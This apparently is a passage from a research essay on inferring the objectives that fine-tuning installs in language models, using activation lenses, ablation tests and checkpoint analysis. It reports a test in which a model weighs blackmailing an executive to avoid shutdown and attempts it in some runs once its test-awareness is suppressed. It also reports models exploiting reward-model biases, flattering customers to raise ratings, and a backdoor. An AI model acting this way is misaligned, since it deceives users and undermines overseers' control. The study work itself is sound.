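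A model may have no particular aim until it works one out. In a well-known test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a company's emails, which reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The J-lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the affair, then "threat", "survival" and "shutdown" as it read about the plan, all before it had written anything. General abilities and the emails were enough to produce these thoughts, so training need not have installed a plan to blackmail executives, and a weight difference may contain no direction for one.

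The model may not act on such a plan. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its written reasoning usually noted that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from its activations, it mentioned being in a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In the large majority of runs it still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong. That reluctance is a lasting disposition, and a training run could weaken it. So a weight comparison might detect the weakening, even if it can't reveal a plan the model hasn't thought of yet.

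Activation methods can also miss an objective. The J-lens covers only what a model is ready to put into words, and its inventors warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might not pass through that part of the activations. An implicit objective made of several habits is a likely example, because each habit can run without the model representing what they achieve together. In that case, an investigator can't read the objective from the weights or the activations and has to propose one and test it.

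### How to test a proposed objective

1. List the behaviours that training installed, using several methods. Remove any that a control fine-tune also shows.
2. Propose objectives that would explain the list. Include the possibility that the behaviours are unrelated habits.
3. Find situations in which these explanations predict different behaviour, and write down the predictions before running the model.
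4. Find a component that might serve the proposed objective, such as a singular direction of the weight difference or a direction in the activations, and remove it.
5. Check whether the behaviours disappear together while unrelated abilities remain. Repeat with random components of the same size.

In the reward-model case, the model's objective might be to please reward models or to please users, or it might just have 52 separate habits. One way to distinguish these explanations is to include in a long prompt a report that reward models now penalise chocolate in recipes. The model should then stop adding chocolate if its objective is to please reward models, but continue if adding it is a habit. The five biases it had not practised were a similar test, which it passed by showing them anyway.

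Testing for an implicit objective instead requires disturbing the model's behaviour. The customer-service model from the first section flatters customers, promises early deliveries and avoids correcting mistakes, all of which raise its satisfaction ratings. If an investigator forbids flattery and the three habits are independent, the other two should stay as they were and the ratings should fall. If the model somehow responds to how satisfied the customer seems, the other two should grow stronger and bring the ratings at least part of the way back. Only the second result would justify speaking of an objective rather than three habits that happen to raise the same ratings.

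Removing a direction from a model can give strong evidence that several habits share a cause. Suppose a model exploits each of ten biases 60% of the time. Removing one direction lowers all ten rates to about 10% and leaves the model's mathematics and grammar intact, while removing random directions leaves the rates near 55%. The ten habits then almost certainly depend on something in common. If only three rates fall, the direction explains at most three of the habits.

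*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a successful removal of this kind, though of good behaviour rather than bad. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its activations. When the researchers removed these representations, most of the improvement disappeared. They edited activations, but one could try the same with parts of a weight difference.

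Behaviours that stop together don't necessarily serve an aim. Many of the 52 biases involve adding something the user didn't ask for, such as a film recommendation or a population figure. A direction that makes answers longer might control all of these, so removing it would stop them all. The predictions in step 3 are also needed, because a tendency to write longer answers wouldn't make the model stop adding chocolate after reading the news about reward models.

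A failed removal doesn't rule out an objective either. Khilar restored the weights that had revealed a trigger and the backdoor still worked, apparently because other layers did the same job. An implicit objective may not even have a component to remove. In the chat model with more praise, setting b to zero makes the level settle at 0 with a neutral user, and setting k to zero makes it rise by 11 with every reply. Either change stops the level from settling at 22, but neither b nor k represents 22. For an objective like this, the best evidence is a correct prediction of where the behaviour will settle under new conditions.

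No study described here carries out all five steps on a weight difference. The replicated reward-model case would be a good place to start, because its aim is known, its training data is public and it already has a candidate feature to remove.

### Inferring objectives from a series of checkpoints

A developer who saved the model at several points during training can watch its behaviour change. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, use this to explain what a reward encouraged. Their method, Obj-Disco, assumes that the reward for a response y to a prompt x is roughly a simple combination of a few objectives that people can understand,

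r(x, y) ≈ C(r₁(x, y), …, r_k(x, y)),

where each rᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for something like clarity or length, and C is a simple function such as a weighted sum. It builds the list one objective at a time.

1. Collect each checkpoint's responses to the same prompts, along with their rewards.
2. Find the prompts whose rewards the current list explains worst.
3. Show a language model how the responses to those prompts changed during training, and ask it to describe the trend.
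4. Choose the description that most improves the explanation of the rewards.
5. Add it to the list if other language models can score it consistently and its average score follows a smooth curve over training. Then repeat.

In one run, Chen and colleagues trained a model with an open-source reward model meant to promote helpfulness. Obj-Disco attributed the reward mainly to clearer practical advice (weight 0.35) and longer answers (0.27), but also to greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). It identified a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 repetitions (58.8%). Asking a language model to guess the objectives from a random sample never identified one. Using a fixed list of 15 objectives written in advance identified one in 15 repetitions (44.1%), and the difference from Obj-Disco could easily be chance. However, a fixed list can't reveal objectives its writers didn't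 think of.

The intermediate checkpoints seem to help. When Chen and colleagues gave the method only the first and last models, it found the misaligned objective in one of four trials, compared with three of four for the full series. Four trials are very few, but the result suggests that comparing just two sets of weights is more likely to miss such an objective.

Chen and colleagues also trained new models on the discovered objectives, and these consistently earned over 90% of the originally trained model's reward. Like the 99% figure from Cai and colleagues, this is a ratio of total scores, so it can overstate how much of the improvement the objectives explain. The match was more modest when people chose which of four models answered most like the original. They picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6% of the time and the untrained model 20.6% of the time.

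Retraining shows that a set of objectives is enough to produce similar behaviour, whereas removal shows whether the existing model depends on a particular component. Chen and colleagues' method describes the incentives in the reward, but a model can respond to the same incentives with a single aim or a set of habits. The method also cannot distinguish between two reward rules that give every training response the same score. Because it accepts only smooth trends, it could reject an objective that appears suddenly late in training.

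The checkpoints are still a good source of candidate objectives for a developer, who could then look in the weight difference for components to remove. An outside investigator usually has only the base and finished models, without the checkpoints or reward scores, and has to propose candidates from the behaviours alone.
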